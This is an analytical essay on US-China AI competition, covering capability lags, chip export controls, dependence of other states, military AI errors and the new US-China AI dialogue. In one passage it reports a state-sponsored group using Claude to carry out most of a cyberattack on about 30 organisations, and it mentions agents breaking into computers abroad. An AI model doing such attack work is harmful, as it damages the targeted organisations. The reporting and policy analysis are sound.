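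The belief that AI will give one state a decisive lead can be dangerous even if it is wrong. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival win. A state might then start a conflict to stop a system that would never have given its rival a decisive lead.

### What a lag of months is worth

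Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind, while the UK AI Security Institute put that lag at four to eight months in December 2025. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. All compare released models, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased ones.

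China may also depend on copying American models to stay this close, and copying is a poor way to overtake them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training.

At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points, roughly half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If both countries keep improving at that pace, the gap stays at 8 points. Differences in adoption can outweigh it. Suppose one country gets a model seven months before another but takes four years to spread it to half its firms, while the other takes three. The second country reaches half its firms five months sooner.

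If AI research suddenly accelerated, the same lag in time would become a larger gap in progress. Suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, and the follower gets the same speedup seven months later. In those seven months, the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. The Centre for Future Generations also expects open-weight developers to fall behind in a fast scenario, because closed laboratories would benefit from their own models and governments would try to prevent misuse.

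### How export controls work

The United States requires licences to export powerful AI chips to China. Since October 2023, its main threshold has been total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

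| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the US export threshold. It is weak for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Because the rule was aimed at training, China could still buy a chip useful for spreading AI through its economy. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December decided to allow the H200 too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 is still the best chip China can buy.

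Controls seem to have left Chinese developers with much less computation. In 2025, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China 15%, although their data covered only a small part of the world's total. If Chinese developers have a fifth as much training computation but equally good methods, and computation and methods together improve fifteenfold a year, their lag should be

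log 5 / log 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months

This matches Epoch AI's average, though perhaps by coincidence. If computation grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same shortage would produce a lag of nearly ten months, even though the gap in ability had not changed. A longer lag after a slowdown would therefore not prove that controls had become more effective.

The controls have had two large gaps. The Center for a New American Security's median estimate is that smugglers brought perhaps 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because those chips never entered China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop these rentals. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia,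 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

Chinese commentators argue that export controls only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent agrees that China is building its own chips and has ordered few H200s, but he thinks it is "probably many years behind". The small number of orders doesn't show how close China is to self-sufficiency, since Beijing may be discouraging purchases to protect its own manufacturers.

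Export controls may also make Taiwan less safe. Its chipmaker TSMC produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a war would end China's supply. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the controls have already cut off much of it, so China has less to lose from a war. TSMC plans to make 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona once its factories there are running, which would also reduce what the United States would lose in a war.

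### States without frontier developers

Most countries will buy AI from abroad. The Government Office for Science expects their fortunes to depend on access to technology, partnerships, and how well they operate between American and Chinese spheres of influence. In its Transformation Economy scenario, most of the profits from AI go overseas.

A country that imports AI services can lose tax revenue. Suppose its firms replace $10 billion of wages with $2 billion of foreign AI services, and the workers don't find new jobs. At a 30% tax on wages, the government loses $3 billion. If the firms keep the $8 billion they save and pay 25% tax on it, the government recovers $2 billion. If a dominant developer charged $6 billion instead, the government would recover only $1 billion, and another $4 billion would leave the country. A state without a frontier developer therefore has a strong interest in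 competition among foreign developers.

A foreign supplier can also withdraw its service. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Open-weight models offer some protection against this. China now leads in these models, and Asia Times reports that in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. A country that relies on Chinese models still needs chips, and it would depend on China for better versions. If progress is steady, that dependence is tolerable, because a year-old model remains useful for most work.

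Some states have bargaining power because they supply something essential. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory. But the Netherlands has mostly followed American policy on exports to China, partly because ASML's machines contain American parts. The European Union also has influence because developers will accept some of its rules rather than lose a market of 450 million people.

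China has the strongest position among suppliers because it dominates rare earth processing and the production of gallium and germanium, which electronics manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. Such threats weaken with repeated use because buyers open mines and find substitutes, just as chip controls encourage China to make its own chips. Both processes take years, so slow AI progress gives each country more time to escape the other's pressure.

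### Imperfect systems in military use

Armed forces can make serious mistakes with AI even without a breakthrough in the technology. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. People were in charge both times, but they had little time and no good independent way to check the system's output.

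A false warning is more dangerous in a crisis because people are more likely to believe it. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of alarms are real. If that chance rises to one in 1,000 in a crisis, about half of alarms are real. But the crisis may bring unusual military movements that set off false alarms. If false alarms become ten times as common, only about 9% of alarms are real, and a commander who still assumes that half are real could start a war by mistake.

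In September 1983, during a tense period, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Ground radar, which worked on a different principle, later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Using a second language model to check the first would be a weaker safeguard than the radar, because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

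Human approval can also become a formality. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that the system was wrong about 10% of the time and that they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person it identified. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that Lavender only helps analysts cross-check information and that analysts must examine each target independently.

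A language model has also given false information to spies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information labelled as secret, so the attackers had to check it. Spies usually have time to test a password, but an officer who receives a missile warning may have only minutes, so the same error rate is much more dangerous for the officer.

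### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They will hold another exchange by November, according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

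The White House called its talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. China called them an AI dialogue and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

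InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that the announcement gives no starting date for the channel and doesn't specify which incidents count or what information each side must share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests one trigger could be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. That trigger would have covered several of the 2026 incidents.

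Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow a machine to choose individual targets within an operation that a person had started. Neither version requires that the person have enough time or information to disagree with the machine.

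China's account is different again. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control but does not mention weapons. The two governments' statements on Xi and Trump's Beijing summit in May were similarly vague. Liu (2026) compared them in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Joe Biden and Xi had made a clearer commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

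None of the announced terms limits training runs, model releases or chip exports. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. Even so, both governments have reasons to talk that don't depend on who is ahead. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover AI agents that nobody controls and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Steady AI progress would give the two governments time to agree on definitions and train staff before the most dangerous systems arrive.

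The United States and China will also need to answer each other's calls. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line.
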